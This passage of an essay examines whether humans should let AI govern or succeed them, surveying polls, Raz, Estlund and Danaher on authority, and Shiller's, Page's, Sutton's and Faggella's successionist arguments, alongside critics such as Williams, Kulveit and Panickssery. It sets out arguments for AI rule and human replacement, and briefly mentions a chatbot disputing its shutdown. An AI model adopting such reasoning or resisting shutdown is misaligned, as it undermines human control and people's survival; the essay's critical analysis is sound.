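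The 64% includes both people who would never allow superhuman AI and people who would allow it once it was proven safe. The institute counted these groups separately for expert-level AI, and found that 17% would never allow it and 40% would hold it back until it is proven safe and controllable. This suggests that outright refusal is a minority view, though more people might refuse superhuman AI.

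Even people who would allow advanced AI want humans to control it, so they haven't agreed to be governed by it. In Scott Alexander's proposal, people ask a godlike AI to arrange the world. The proposal requires the AI to have good aims but doesn't require anyone to be able to stop it. The survey didn't ask about such an arrangement. It found that around half of respondents expect advanced AI to arrive quickly and with minimal safeguards, though very few want this.

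The institute had asked more directly in 2017, when its president, Max Tegmark, published a book about the future of AI. In the online *Superintelligence survey*, Tegmark (2017) asked whether people wanted superintelligence, who should be in control if it arrived, and which of 12 imagined futures they preferred. The published results cover the first 14,866 volunteers, who had come across the book or the website and cared enough to answer, so their views can't be taken to represent the public's.

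### Developers who would accept AI rule

Some people who build AI seem more willing to be governed by it than the public is. Teslo writes that many people she has met in San Francisco see handing control to a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes, a view called "handoverism". Handoverists want humanity to survive in comfort under an AI that sets its direction, unlike people who want humans to disappear.

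Her report is an anecdote, and nobody knows how common the view is in the laboratories. The man who told her that AI rule wasn't his preferred outcome added that it was much better than his worst fear, that everyone might die. Preferring AI rule to extinction doesn't mean he would choose it if there were a safe alternative. If he were asked in a survey whether AI rule would be a good outcome, he might say yes, and the results might not show that he was comparing it with extinction.

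Others close to the technology disagree. At a workshop on AI and democracy, 57 participants voted on 33 statements, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *‘Supercooperation’*. They disagreed most with a prediction that by 2036 humans will be better off handing decisions to AI agents, because people don't know what they want. Some may have been rejecting that insulting reason rather than the prediction.

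### Does a wiser AI have a right to rule?

People can be wrong to refuse a ruler as well as to accept one. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz's account of authority in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) seems to support obeying an AI if it is wise enough. On his account, a directive normally has authority over you if following it helps you act on the reasons you already have better than following your own judgment would.

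Suppose a woman who fishes for a living has good reason to leave enough fish in the bay for next year, but is bad at estimating how many that is. An AI that tracks the stock sets her a weekly limit. By keeping to it, she more reliably does what she already had reason to do. The limit has to replace her own estimate, because if she followed it only when she agreed with it, she would be relying on her own judgment again. The AI has authority because it serves her aims, and she doesn't have to regard it as her superior.

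On Raz's account, an AI has to earn authority separately for each person and each subject. An AI that is right about fish therefore has no authority over school lessons, and perhaps none over a marine biologist who knows the bay better than it does. The same argument would seem to give authority over everything to an AI that understood everybody's reasons better than they did, but that standard is very hard to meet. People also need good grounds for believing that the AI does better than they would. They can check a fishing limit against next year's catch, but Teslo asks how anyone could establish that an AI is benevolent enough to run the world, which people could test only after handing over control.

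Raz also made an exception for matters in which deciding for yourself matters more than deciding correctly. An AI might choose a better husband for the woman than she would, even by her own standards, and she would still have reason to choose for herself. How far this exception extends to politics is less clear. When a town decides how much fish it can safely catch, getting the answer right seems to matter most. But whether it should remain a fishing town or build hotels depends partly on what its people want to become, and if an AI decided that for them, they would lose something even if they liked the result.

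A defender of AI rule could reply that each voter would give up very little, since one vote in a million almost never changes the result. But residents can govern a town together even though none of them controls it alone, and they would lose this if an AI took over. The answers in the Global Dialogues fit Raz's exception, because people who refuse to let AI make the rules even when it is more accurate are treating lawmaking as something people must do themselves. They may be wrong to extend the exception to so much of politics, since a mistaken law also harms people who had no say in it.

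The political philosopher David Estlund argues that knowing better than others does not by itself give someone the right to rule them. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he was objecting to rule by the best-informed humans, but the objection also applies to machines. A dietitian at a dinner party may know what every guest should eat, but she has no right to order for them. As Estlund puts it, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He argues that political power needs a justification that no reasonable point of view would reject, and reasonable people disagree about who is wise. They might agree on which AI best predicts fish stocks, but they would not agree on which best weighs jobs against forests, and choosing one would already settle much of that disagreement.

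Raz's account can survive part of this criticism. The woman may have good reason to follow the limit even if nobody is entitled to force it on her. But governments do force people, so an AI that governs would need a right to do so, not just good advice. A vote could provide that right. If a majority gave an AI power over fishing limits, the AI's authority would come from the vote rather than its wisdom, and the next majority could take the power away. If the arrangement were permanent, later generations would have to obey an AI they had never chosen, and the original vote would look less and less like their consent. Whether a public has delegated its authority or lost it therefore depends largely on whether it can take the decision back.

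That power is of little use to people who can't tell when to use it. John Danaher, a legal scholar and philosopher, raised this worry in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), where "algocracy" means government by algorithm. He argued that a public decision is legitimate partly because people can take part in it and understand it, and that algorithms may prevent both, however good the results. Suppose an Albanian builder loses a road contract because software scored his bid at 61 and a rival's at 64. Rama has promised that the builder can check every page, but this helps only if the pages explain the score in terms that the builder, or someone on his side, can understand and dispute.

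Citizens don't understand everything that judges and central bankers do, but other judges and economists can check their decisions and tell the public when something has gone wrong. A sufficiently advanced AI might make decisions that no human could check. Danaher considered both resisting such systems and adapting to them, and doubted that either would fully solve the problem.

Having an AI explain every decision would help less than one might hope, because people can find an explanation satisfying without testing it. Many did when a chatbot explained its wrong answers to puzzles.

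## Why do some people want AI to succeed humanity?

Some successionists would accept the end of humanity if the AI that followed had better lives than people do, or did more good in the universe. Handoverists, by contrast, want people to live on in comfort. Some successionists offer arguments that critics can check step by step, while others rely on comparisons with evolution or parenthood, so an objection to one successionist's case may not apply to another's.

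### An argument from better lives

In 2017, the philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argued for human extinction from a principle that sounds harmless:

1. If people can make the lives of future generations much better at a comparatively small cost to themselves, they should, even if this changes who those future generations are.
2. People will be able to create artificial beings whose lives are much better than human lives and take fewer resources to sustain.
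3. Humans could die out and leave the planet to such beings at a comparatively small cost to the people alive at the time.
4. Therefore, once humans can create such beings, they should arrange their own extinction.

Shiller supports the principle about future generations with a case in which people make future lives worse. Suppose one generation burns so much fuel that its great-grandchildren live in a ruined climate. Burning that much fuel also changes who meets and has children, so the people in the ruined climate would not otherwise have existed. If their lives are still worth living, the fuel has not made any of them worse off. Most people still think the earlier generation did wrong. If they are right, it must have done wrong by choosing worse lives over better ones. Shiller thinks it is hard to accept this while denying that people also have a reason to choose much better lives over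 ordinary ones.

He mostly assumes that the better lives are possible. He takes for granted that artificial minds could resemble human minds in every way that matters morally, including consciousness, and that their designers could leave out faults such as ageing and cruelty. Humans have these faults because evolution selected for survival rather than happiness.

Shiller suggests that humanity could die out without anyone being killed. Each generation might have fewer children than the last, or raise artificial ones instead, and the last humans would have each other and their artificial offspring for company. He doesn't want anyone to stop people from having children. He leaves open whether humans have a duty to die out, saying only that doing so would be "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species".

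Invented figures help show which premises the argument depends on. Suppose a town has enough resources for 1,000 humans in each generation, and every life is scored from 0 (no better than no life at all) to 100 (the best possible). Human lives average 60, while artificial lives average 90 and use half the resources.

| | Humans | Artificial beings |
|---|---|---|
| Number in each generation | 1,000 | 2,000 |
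| Average welfare | 60 | 90 |
| Total welfare | 60,000 | 180,000 |

Replacement adds 120,000 points in every generation. If the last 1,000 humans each lose 5 points because they have no human children, the town loses 5,000 points, but only once.

If the artificial beings act happy but feel nothing, they have no welfare, and the town loses 60,000 points in every generation. If a resident thinks there is a 40% chance that they are conscious, the expected total is 40% of 180,000, or 72,000, which is still more than 60,000. If she goes by expected totals, she has to favour replacement even though she thinks it will probably leave the town with nobody who feels anything. Shiller calls it very reasonable to doubt that people could ever know whether artificial minds are conscious. But he points out that a sceptic who relies on this doubt will have no moral objection left if science removes it.

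The table also compares two populations, only one of which will ever exist. Some people think an act can be good or bad only if it affects someone who will exist whatever happens. For them, only the 5,000 points count, and replacement is purely a loss. Shiller needs some way to compare populations with different members, but he doesn't need to add up their welfare, since the artificial beings also have higher average welfare, at 90 compared with 60.

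The 5 points are the easiest figure to dispute, because they depend on what people want. A man who never wanted children might lose nothing, while a woman who has spent thirty years compiling a dictionary of her grandparents' language, for speakers who will now never exist, might lose most of what made the work worthwhile. Simply adding up gains and losses would still favor extinction, since one generation's gain would exceed the cost even if the last humans lost all 60 points each. Shiller's principle requires more than a favorable total, and he accepts that it supports extinction only if people could carry it out "in relative comfort". His argument therefore weakens the more strongly people want human successors, whether or not they can justify wanting them.

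Shiller also considers whether humans could improve themselves instead. He expects designing new beings to be easier than improving humans, and argues that even a perfected human would still need food and land. Some people may value humans for the sake of diversity, as they might value pandas, but he replies that artificial beings could be far more varied than people are. He would also allow a token number of humans to live on in small communities. This is a large concession because it allows succession without extinction, as in a town with 50 humans and 1,900 artificial beings.

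Eric Dietrich, in *After The Humans Are Gone* (2007), had reached a similar conclusion from human wrongdoing. He blamed evolution for much of the worst of it, including rape and child abuse, and doubted that education could cure it. He wanted people to build machines with only the good parts of humanity, after which "we should exit, stage left". He predicted that the unsolved problems of philosophy would fill these machines with wonder, in answer to the worry that such rational machines would feel no awe and so create no art or science. A more serious weakness in his argument is that people can restrain inherited tendencies. Dietrich cites a finding that having a stepfather is the best predictor of whether a child will suffer abuse, but this could be true even if most stepfathers never harm a child.

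### Killing people and having no children

Adding up welfare implies that killing people to free up resources for artificial lives can be an improvement, a conclusion Shiller wouldn't accept. If someone painlessly killed the town's 1,000 humans halfway through their lives, they would lose 30 points each, or 30,000 in total, but the resources they would have used could support artificial lives worth 90,000.

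The philosopher Peter Singer raised the underlying question about animals, arguing that it can be permissible to painlessly kill an animal that has no awareness of itself, provided that one also creates another whose life will contain at least as much good. He called such animals "replaceable" and denied that people are. Jeff McMahan (2025), in *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?*, agrees that people are not replaceable but argues that Singer never managed to explain why.

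McMahan's own explanation starts from a person's interest in continuing to live. This interest is stronger the better her future would be and the more closely her present mind is connected to her future mind, for example through memories and plans. An adult's interest is therefore far stronger than a newborn's. McMahan also holds that satisfying an interest someone already has matters more than producing the same benefit by creating someone new. Enough happy new beings could still outweigh one person's interest in living, so he adds a moral constraint against killing people who have done nothing to make themselves liable to be killed. The constraint is not absolute, but he thinks it is strong enough that replacing a person is never permissible in practice.

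McMahan's reasoning is an objection to murdering the townspeople, but not to humanity ending because people stop having children. In that case, nobody dies early, and the children people would have had lose nothing, because they never exist. McMahan even agrees with Shiller that there is a moral reason to create beings with good lives. He rejects the view that only effects on those who will exist anyway matter, because that view would give people no reason to avoid creating someone whose whole life was misery.

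McMahan does give reasons to shrink the benefit in the table. Creating a person who will live to 80, instead of a different person who will live to 60, replaces a possible life with a better one, and this may matter as much as saving a 60-year-old who will then live to 80. But he finds it hard to believe that adding an extra person who will live to 60 matters as much as saving a 20-year-old who will then live to 80, although each act adds 60 years of good life.

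The town gains 120,000 points, of which 30,000 come from giving 1,000 artificial beings better lives than 1,000 humans would have had. The other 90,000 come from creating 1,000 additional beings, so someone who doubts that additional lives count for much can discard three quarters of the gain. The remaining 30,000 points are six times the assumed loss to the last humans, but this margin shrinks if each of them really loses 20 points instead of 5, or if the interests of living people deserve extra weight, as McMahan thinks.

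Extinction through childlessness would also be hard to achieve in practice. If 900 of the townspeople have no children but the other 100 raise large families, the human population could recover within a few generations. Humans would die out only if nearly everybody in every country chose not to have children, and the few children born anyway later chose the same. A government could try to force people to remain childless, but Shiller says that his argument doesn't justify imposing the change on people who object. So even if he is right about what would be good, humans will probably continue to exist unless almost nobody wants children or somebody stops those who do from having them.

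### The next step of evolution

Many technologists who welcome succession see AI as the next stage of a process that has already led from simple life to human intelligence, and don't base their view on a calculation of anyone's welfare. Google co-founder Larry Page argued at Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015 that "digital life is the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, according to Frank Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*. This account comes from Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, so these are Page's views as Tegmark remembered them. Page apparently wanted people to stop restraining digital minds and "let the best minds win".

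Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, computer science's most prestigious prize, put the idea more cautiously. He told David A. Price that he saw nothing "sacred about human DNA" and noted that most species eventually die out. If humans really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, he thought their disappearance would be OK. Price reported this in an October 2025 Wall Street Journal essay, which Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes at length.

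The problem with this argument is that evolution favours whatever survives and reproduces, including tapeworms. Scott Alexander's *Should The Future Be Human?* describes an AI that kills everybody and turns the galaxy into paperclips. It isn't conscious, makes no art and has no interest in philosophy, yet it would have won the evolutionary competition. Page could mean either the strongest or the most valuable minds when he speaks of the "best" ones, and his conclusion is attractive only if they are the same.

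Sutton avoids this mistake by saying "if". But he needs a standard for what makes one universe better than another, and the history of life doesn't provide one. He could borrow Shiller's, but then the evolutionary story would add nothing to the argument. Guillaume Verdon, who founded the effective accelerationism movement, is more open about lacking such a standard. He describes the movement as a "meta-religion" of faith in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems, according to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026).

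### AI as a descendant

Hans Moravec, a futurist who wrote about robots, regarded intelligent machines as "mind children", or "ourselves in more potent form", and was not much alarmed by the prospect of them taking over. Sutton also compares AI to children when he asks whether parents would want a button to switch off a child who misbehaved.

Robin Hanson argues in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* that AIs can literally be humanity's descendants. In his general version of Darwin's theory, a thing's descendants are later things that it causes to exist, that resemble it, and that tend to produce more of the same. This includes a person's children, but also the novels that an earlier novel inspires. Human evolution has worked mainly through culture for a very long time, and AI is inheriting nearly all the human culture it can. Hanson observes that evolved creatures are wary of rivals who live alongside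 them but indulge their descendants, even very different ones. He concludes that people should treat future AI as descendants.

Readers replied that Hanson had broadened the meaning of a word without giving anyone a reason to care about what it now included. A grandmother loves her grandson because she knows him, or because he is a human being who will feel much as she does, not because he meets a definition. If the definition also covers a chatbot, she doesn't have to love the chatbot too.

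Hanson's own criteria also weaken his argument. He includes those "who least hurt other descendants" among the descendants most worth indulging, and an AI that displaced everybody's grandchildren would do badly on that test. His argument therefore supports, at most, welcoming AI into the family alongside human children. Sutton's comparison has the same limit, since parents who refuse to fit a child with an off switch would still stop that child from hurting a sibling.

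### A worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, argues that only some AI would deserve to succeed humanity. He compares consciousness, meaning the capacity for experience and moral value, to a flame, and humanity to the torch that now carries it. If an AI could carry the flame much further, and have joys and forms of value beyond human imagination, Faggella thinks people should let it. He calls such an AI a "worthy successor". Alexander's paperclip machine would fail his conditions, though it might easily pass Page's test.

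But Teslo's doubt about whether people could test an AI before handing over control applies here too. An AI with no inner life might still write beautifully about feeling joy, because it learned how from millions of human descriptions. As AI gets better at persuading people, they can rely less on how worthy it seems. If they wrongly judged an AI worthy of succeeding them, there might be nobody left to notice the mistake.

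Faggella's image also doesn't explain why the old torch has to go out. One torch can light another and keep burning, so a successor could spread consciousness to other stars while people kept living on Earth. He needs a reason why humans and AI can't both have what they need. Shiller's reason is that resources are finite, but this is less convincing across a galaxy than within one town.

### Counting successionists

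Sigal Samuel, who wrote the Vox article, attended Faggella's invitation-only "Worthy Successor" symposium in New York in September 2025. The attendees included staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and people from think tanks that shape American AI policy. A researcher at a major AI company told her he was fine with humans not surviving, because the human spirit would live on in machines that had learned from human writing.

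Samuel concludes that successionism is "not a fringe view" and is becoming highly influential. Her evidence is stronger on how influential the view is than on how many people hold it. Attending an event doesn't make someone a believer. One speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, told the audience that he wanted AI to remain a tool, and Faggella replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with Carson. Vox also quotes Sam Altman's post to Verdon, "you cannot outaccelerate me," but someone can boast about building AI quickly without wanting it to replace people.

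Price called the view a niche position with influential believers. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, told him that such ideas are a common topic when AI researchers meet, and that the people who hold them are few but "positioned in stations of great influence". These are the impressions of well-connected observers. No survey appears to have counted how many people in AI laboratories hold the view, so claims that they are many or few have little support.

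The term "AI successionism" makes supporters harder to count. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, Émile Torres (2026) objects that it obscures a second group, who want transformed humans to take over instead of AI. Members of this group hope to merge with machines or upload their minds to computers, and many strongly reject giving the world to a separate artificial species. Torres cites Altman, who has argued that people must merge with machines to survive, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who has written that digital copies of human minds might one day help humanity overcome its physical limits.

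The distinction affects whether people would choose replacement. A woman who uploads her mind expects to survive as the intelligence that takes over, and she might be horrified by Shiller's proposal. A pollster who asked whether humanity should "give way to something better" would record the same answer for both of them.

Torres also calls both groups "pro-extinctionist", which is harder to defend. Some people want enhanced humans to live alongside ordinary ones. Torres thinks they are deceiving themselves, since the enhanced would have no use for the rest and would want their resources. That prediction may be right, but people who reject it don't want extinction. Samuel reported that some guests at the symposium hoped to keep a version of humanity going.

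### Musk and the bootloader

Even one person can be hard to classify, as Elon Musk's posts show. In August 2014, he tweeted, "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader", according to Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*. A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main software. On 5 October 2026, Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars "is a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

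Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, collects some reactions to Elon Musk's post. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that the world's richest man was ready to replace humans with machines, and Dean Ball, who works for a rival of Musk's AI company, xAI, also took Musk to mean that people were building a successor species. Mother Jones (*Elon Musk hopes his new factory will help AI supplant life*, 2026) read the post the same way and asked xAI whether successionism was company policy, but got no immediate reply. IBTimes UK (*Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence*, 2026) was more reserved, describing the post as a new version of an old warning from a man who still talks about the risks of AI.

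The wording allows either interpretation. A bootloader has nothing to do once the main software is running, but it normally stays on the computer. Musk didn't say what would happen to people after the superintelligence had left for the stars, or that he wanted them gone.

Musk's other remarks are inconsistent. Discussing a long interview Musk gave early in the year, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) judged in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that Musk didn't seem very concerned about whether humans survive, as long as the AI that remains is conscious and intelligent. But on 1 December, Musk told another podcast that he wanted a future in which humanity and AI both flourish (Gândul, *Elon Musk, teorii uluitoare despre extratereștri, roboți și Dumnezeu*, 2026, in Romanian). Mowshowitz warns that Musk often says things that are plainly false, so the later statement doesn't settle what he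 believes, but it is a reason not to count him as a successionist based on one sentence.

### Why the idea appeals to people who build AI

Jan Kulveit, in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, suggests that the idea that AI should succeed humanity spreads because it relieves an inner conflict. Most people who work on making AI more capable know the argument that much more powerful minds could escape human control, but they also want to see themselves as good. A researcher may also feel sad that machines will soon outdo her at the work she is proudest of. If she comes to believe that AI is humanity's rightful heir, she can see her work as heroic and the outcome she dreaded as a happy one.

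According to Kulveit, successionists can build their belief mostly from ideas people already hold, such as disgust at human cruelty, opposition to racism (extended to machines), love for their children, and faith in progress. He notes that AI builders more often comfort themselves with other beliefs, such as that it is better for responsible people to develop the technology first. He expects the people closest to the work to feel the most conflict about it.

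Kulveit supports this account with quotations, but nobody has measured whether AI builders with more inner conflict are more drawn to succession. Even if successionism turned out to be more common in AI laboratories, that might be because people who already liked the idea were keener to work there. The account also doesn't fit Dietrich and Shiller, who were writing for readers of philosophy years before ChatGPT. Shiller's argument doesn't depend on anything an anxious engineer would need to believe about herself.

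A comforting belief can still be true. A nervous passenger badly wants to believe that flying is safe, and accident records, not her motives, show that it is. But Kulveit's explanation does affect how much other people should defer to AI builders. If Kulveit is right that builders have a strong motive to favour succession whatever the arguments, then even a hundred of them agreeing would be poor evidence that the arguments are good.

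Kulveit considers successionism false and dangerous, but he acknowledges that his account of its spread doesn't address whether it is true. In an appendix, he argues that people could become much wiser, individually and collectively, and still decide to hand over the future later, whereas extinction would leave nobody to reconsider. He also accuses successionists of arguing that some form of succession might one day be good, then acting as if they had shown that the likely form is good. The same objection would apply to Shiller's argument if someone used it to defend today's AI, since his conclusion covers only beings whose lives are known to be much better than human lives.

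One reader complained that Kulveit had analysed his opponents' psychology before answering them, and that someone could write much the same essay about people who fear AI. Successionists also analyse the psychology of people who prefer humans. Lanier described a feeling among AI researchers that such people are "infested with a reprehensible mind virus", and he had heard at conferences that having children makes people too committed to the human species. Raising a child may well strengthen that commitment, and building AI may weaken it, but neither effect shows who is mistaken. Shiller likewise compares attachment to humanity with bias over race and sex, but he has to show that the attachment is equally unjustified for the comparison to succeed.

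## Is preferring humans to AI a prejudice?

Shiller is accusing people of speciesism, or unjustifiably favouring their own species, when he compares attachment to humanity with bias over race and sex. Peter Singer made this charge famous in arguments about animals, and people now make it in arguments about AI too. According to *Should The Future Be Human?*, at the birthday party where Larry Page defended digital life, he called Elon Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans. Musk replied that he was pro-human.

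Whether preferring humans to AI is a prejudice affects what people would choose. Many people who grew up with racial prejudices gave them up after careful thought. If preferring humans is the same kind of mistake, people might give that up too, so it would be a stated preference but not a considered one. If it isn't a mistake, people could keep preferring humans however much they reflected, even if they accepted that AI would do better.

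### Mattering to whom?

The best-known defence of favouring humans is Bernard Williams's *The Human Prejudice* (2006). Williams, a British philosopher, was writing mainly about animals, though he also used examples from science fiction. He argued that people can favour humans without thinking them more important than other creatures in the scheme of things, as critics often assume they must. He thought there was no cosmic point of view from which anything could be important, so it makes no sense to despair at how little human life matters to the cosmos or to boast of how much. In his view, human beings simply matter more to us, and we are the ones deciding what to do.

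Critics then ask for a reason, since "he's one of us" is also what a racist might say. Williams replied that "it's a human being" is itself a reason. People who hear that humans are trapped in a burning building send help without asking how clever or self-aware they are. He argued that racists and sexists have seldom relied on race or sex alone. When they had to justify themselves, they claimed that black people or women were less intelligent or less moral, and these false claims helped sustain an unjust system. He accepted that this difference doesn't prove that favouring humans is free of prejudice.

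Williams also asked the critics why the traits they favor matter. Singer, for example, thinks people should look at an individual's self-awareness and rationality, not its species. If these traits matter because people value them, then being human matters for the same reason. If they matter because the universe is better for containing them, the critic is relying on the cosmic viewpoint again.

This shows that Singer's standard has no firmer foundation than Williams's, but it doesn't show that every loyalty is acceptable. A racist could equally say that his race matters to him and that there is no cosmic standard to judge this by. Williams needs a way to tell good loyalties from bad ones, and he points out that the people whom racists and sexists exclude can speak for themselves and demand a justification. A white man who asks only how "we" should treat "them" is therefore already prejudiced.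 Animals can't take part in the discussion, so the only possible question is how humans should treat them.

AI may remove this difference. A chatbot can already ask why someone should be allowed to switch it off, and dispute the answer, though nobody knows whether it means anything by this. If an AI ever did mean it, a person who asked only how humans should treat AI would be making the same mistake Williams saw in the white man. She could still favour humans, but she would have to give the AI a reason.

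### Benevolent managers

Williams ended by imagining benevolent, reasonable aliens who are far better than humans at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much cultural independence leads to conflict, so they would painlessly remove people's prejudices and some of their cultural peculiarities. Some humans would collaborate, and others would resist under a slogan such as "Defend humanity". Williams compared the resisters to a people defending its culture against assimilation. He argued that people already have an ethical idea of loyalty to their species, but have never had to spell it out because no other creature on Earth could appeal to a loyalty of its own.

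In a harder version of Williams's case, the aliens know human history well and conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone. Someone committed to judging impartially might agree with them. If she hesitated, she couldn't be sure that her hesitation was more than another self-serving prejudice. Williams thought the only question left at that point is "Which side are you on?"

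An AI that arranged the world as it saw fit would be much like these alien managers, except that humans could avoid it if enough of them agreed not to build it. Humans have no say in whether the aliens arrive, and would have to fight or outwit them to keep their independence.

Singer answered Williams in 2009. Christopher Grau's *A Sensible Speciesism?* (2016), which defends Williams, quotes Singer's view that the right and courageous answer is "I'm on the side that does what is right." Singer grouped loyalty to species with loyalty to tribe, country and race. He thought it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge could ever find that removing humanity was the only way to avoid much greater misery, but if that were so, he thought humans should accept the verdict.

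Singer's reply shows that the alien example doesn't refute impartial ethics, because someone can accept the unwelcome conclusion without giving up the theory. However, Singer assumes that the right side is the one an impartial judge would choose, which is what Williams disputed. If loyalty can be part of acting rightly, humans who resist the aliens can also claim to be doing what is right. Singer's reply therefore doesn't refute Williams's claim that species loyalty is a coherent ethical idea.

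Another of Williams's arguments doesn't hold up. Some utilitarians judge actions by imagining an observer who takes in everyone's suffering equally. Williams objected that this observer's experience would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone truly guided by it would want to annihilate the planet. Singer pointed out that the observer would take in happiness as well. Grau answers that no sane being could bear so much suffering, whatever joy came with it. But an impartial judge only needs to add up the suffering and happiness, not feel them, just as an auditor can add up a town's debts without feeling each debtor's dread.

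### Species, humanity and personhood

Julian Savulescu, an Oxford bioethicist, replied to Williams in 2010 that species is arbitrary because it depends only on genes or on who can interbreed. He argued that if people discovered that half the population was made of silicon rather than carbon, they would probably keep treating their neighbours as before, so species can't be what they care about. Grau answers that "human" in moral thought is an everyday idea, much older than genetics, and that the silicon neighbours would still count as human.

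Savulescu's example shows that biology alone cannot justify loyalty to humans. Grau saves Williams's position by basing the loyalty on something closer to a shared way of life, but this no longer clearly separates humans from AI. A robot that had grown up in a family, or a mind copied from a human brain, might qualify, though a chatbot that has learned from human writing but has never been a child or feared growing old probably would not.

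Savulescu mainly asks what humans would owe to beings with greatly enhanced minds. He treats moral status as a matter of degree, so beings with superior mental capacities would have stronger claims than ordinary people. According to Grau, Savulescu concedes that humans might have reason to create "vastly superior lives" instead of continuing the human line. If such beings came to kill people, Savulescu would still let the victims resist out of self-interest. Grau objects that this does not address Williams's question, which was whether an impartial morality could justify resistance. Savulescu allows people to resist only by putting morality aside, so Williams's challenge remains unanswered for anyone who thinks that resisting would be right and not merely understandable.

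The philosopher Shelly Kagan long found Singer's charge of speciesism compelling, but in *What's wrong with speciesism?* (2016) he argues that Singer fails to show that speciesism is a mere prejudice. Singer relies on the principle that equal interests deserve equal consideration. In an abstract included in GREEA's *New paper of F. Jaquet, « WHAT'S WRONG WITH SPECIESISM »*, François Jaquet presents Kagan's criticism as a dilemma. If the principle means that only the size of an interest affects how much it counts, it faces counterexamples. A possible counterexample is a mugger and his victim who are equally badly hurt when a single ambulance arrives. Many people would treat the victim first. If the principle lets other morally relevant facts count, then Singer has assumed that species isn't one of them, which is what he needed to prove.

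Kagan thinks most people give weight to being a person, meaning roughly a being that is aware of itself and can reason and plan. He doesn't defend loyalty to humans. In a lecture reported in *The Moral Significance of Animal Suffering*, he says nobody thinks Superman is less important because he belongs to another species. In Kagan's own version of the view, "modal personism", beings who could have been persons also count for more, such as a human whose brain never developed normally. McMahan objects in *On ‘Modal Personism’* (2015) that no person could have come into existence with a body that lacked the genes for a normal brain. Kagan isn't confident that modal personism can be defended.

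Kagan's view would justify preferring humans to any AI that isn't a person, however capable, but not to an AI that is a person, because such an AI would be in Superman's position. The view can therefore explain the rush to the burning building, but it doesn't justify Williams's resisters in opposing the aliens, who are persons too.

The Superman example is also less decisive than it looks, because Superman grew up on a farm in Kansas with human parents, so Grau could count him as human in the everyday sense. A better test would be to imagine a million of Superman's people arriving to manage the Earth. Some people might be less relaxed about them. *Kagan on Speciesism and Modal Personism*, which defends a version of Kagan's view, also objects to the sort of argument he uses to show that most people are not speciesists.

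### Family and strangers

Nina Panickssery, an AI researcher who opposes successionism, compares humanity to a family. She prefers her relatives to random people with similar traits, and would not have them killed or sterilised so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place. She feels the same way about humans and AI. She says that she wants her own kind to continue, and that successionists ask her to ignore this. She doesn't claim that only flesh and blood can have value, which she agrees would be hard to justify.

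The comparison works well in one respect. A father who refuses to exchange his son for a kinder boy can know that the other boy is kinder. He refuses because he loves his son, and people don't transfer their love to whoever has better qualities. Telling him more about the other boy's merits doesn't address that reason. Panickssery adds that her preference is biological, but that doesn't justify it, since people also have a biological urge to hurt those who oppose them.

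The comparison is weaker for humanity as a whole, because most humans are strangers to one another. In *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016) examine when partiality is justified, meaning when people may give extra weight to those with whom they have a special relation. Suppose two strangers are drowning on one side of a pier and your brother on the other, and you can reach only one side. It seems permissible to save your brother, but it would be wrong to save a lone stranger instead of the two because he shared your race or sex. Justified partiality therefore requires an attachment worth valuing, and belonging to the same category isn't enough.

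Humanity is hard to place between these cases. Its more than eight billion members are almost all strangers to one another, but some philosophers defend partiality towards fellow citizens, who are mostly strangers too.

If relationships justify partiality, they may also justify it towards some AI. Parents love adopted children as their own, so partiality doesn't have to depend on biological ties. A widower who has talked to the same AI every evening for ten years may have more history with it than with his neighbours, and he might feel loyal to it but not to them.

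Panickssery would find it odd to tell others to prefer her family to their own, but she expects them to agree that everyone may prefer their own. Every human belongs to somebody's family, so people could all refuse a plan to replace humanity, each for the sake of a few people they love, without having to love strangers. This argument works best against a plan that would kill or sterilise people. It is weaker if people freely have fewer children until no humans are left, because nobody then loses a relative against their will.

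She would accept even very large changes, as long as each generation gave rise to the next and endorsed it. She contrasts human evolution with an imaginary history in which apes raise llamas for meat. The llamas eventually become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the apes and take over the planet. They might run it better, but the apes would have no descendants to enjoy it.

### Aliens who come to kill

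Scott Alexander imagines an alien fleet on its way to kill all humans and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than humans, and presumably are conscious and have their own hopes. Alexander bets that even Page would want people to defeat the aliens if they could do it with some clever trick.

Williams had called cases like this ethically easy, and they provide little support for species loyalty. Alexander himself appeals to rights to life, liberty and property, which the aliens would violate. He points out that it would be strange to call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. The reverse case supports his explanation. If a human fleet set out to exterminate peaceful aliens and take their planet, humans ought to side with the aliens.

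Rights don't settle what to do about an AI that never uses force. Alexander says he would be readier to accept such an AI as a successor if it were conscious, because a universe without consciousness might have lost everything that matters. He would also want AIs to be distinct individuals instead of one hive mind, and to care about art, science and philosophy. An AI with almost any goal would pursue some of these, since even his paperclip machine would study physics to make better paperclips. But music might disappear, because it seems to be a by-product of how human brains work.

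Most people would agree that consciousness matters, but Alexander's other conditions are less impartial. A hive mind that had never heard music might still have a wonderful life. By asking for individuals who make art, he is asking for successors in whom humans could recognise something of themselves. Williams would not have seen this as a flaw, since he thought people can judge only from their own point of view.

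### Keeping what already exists

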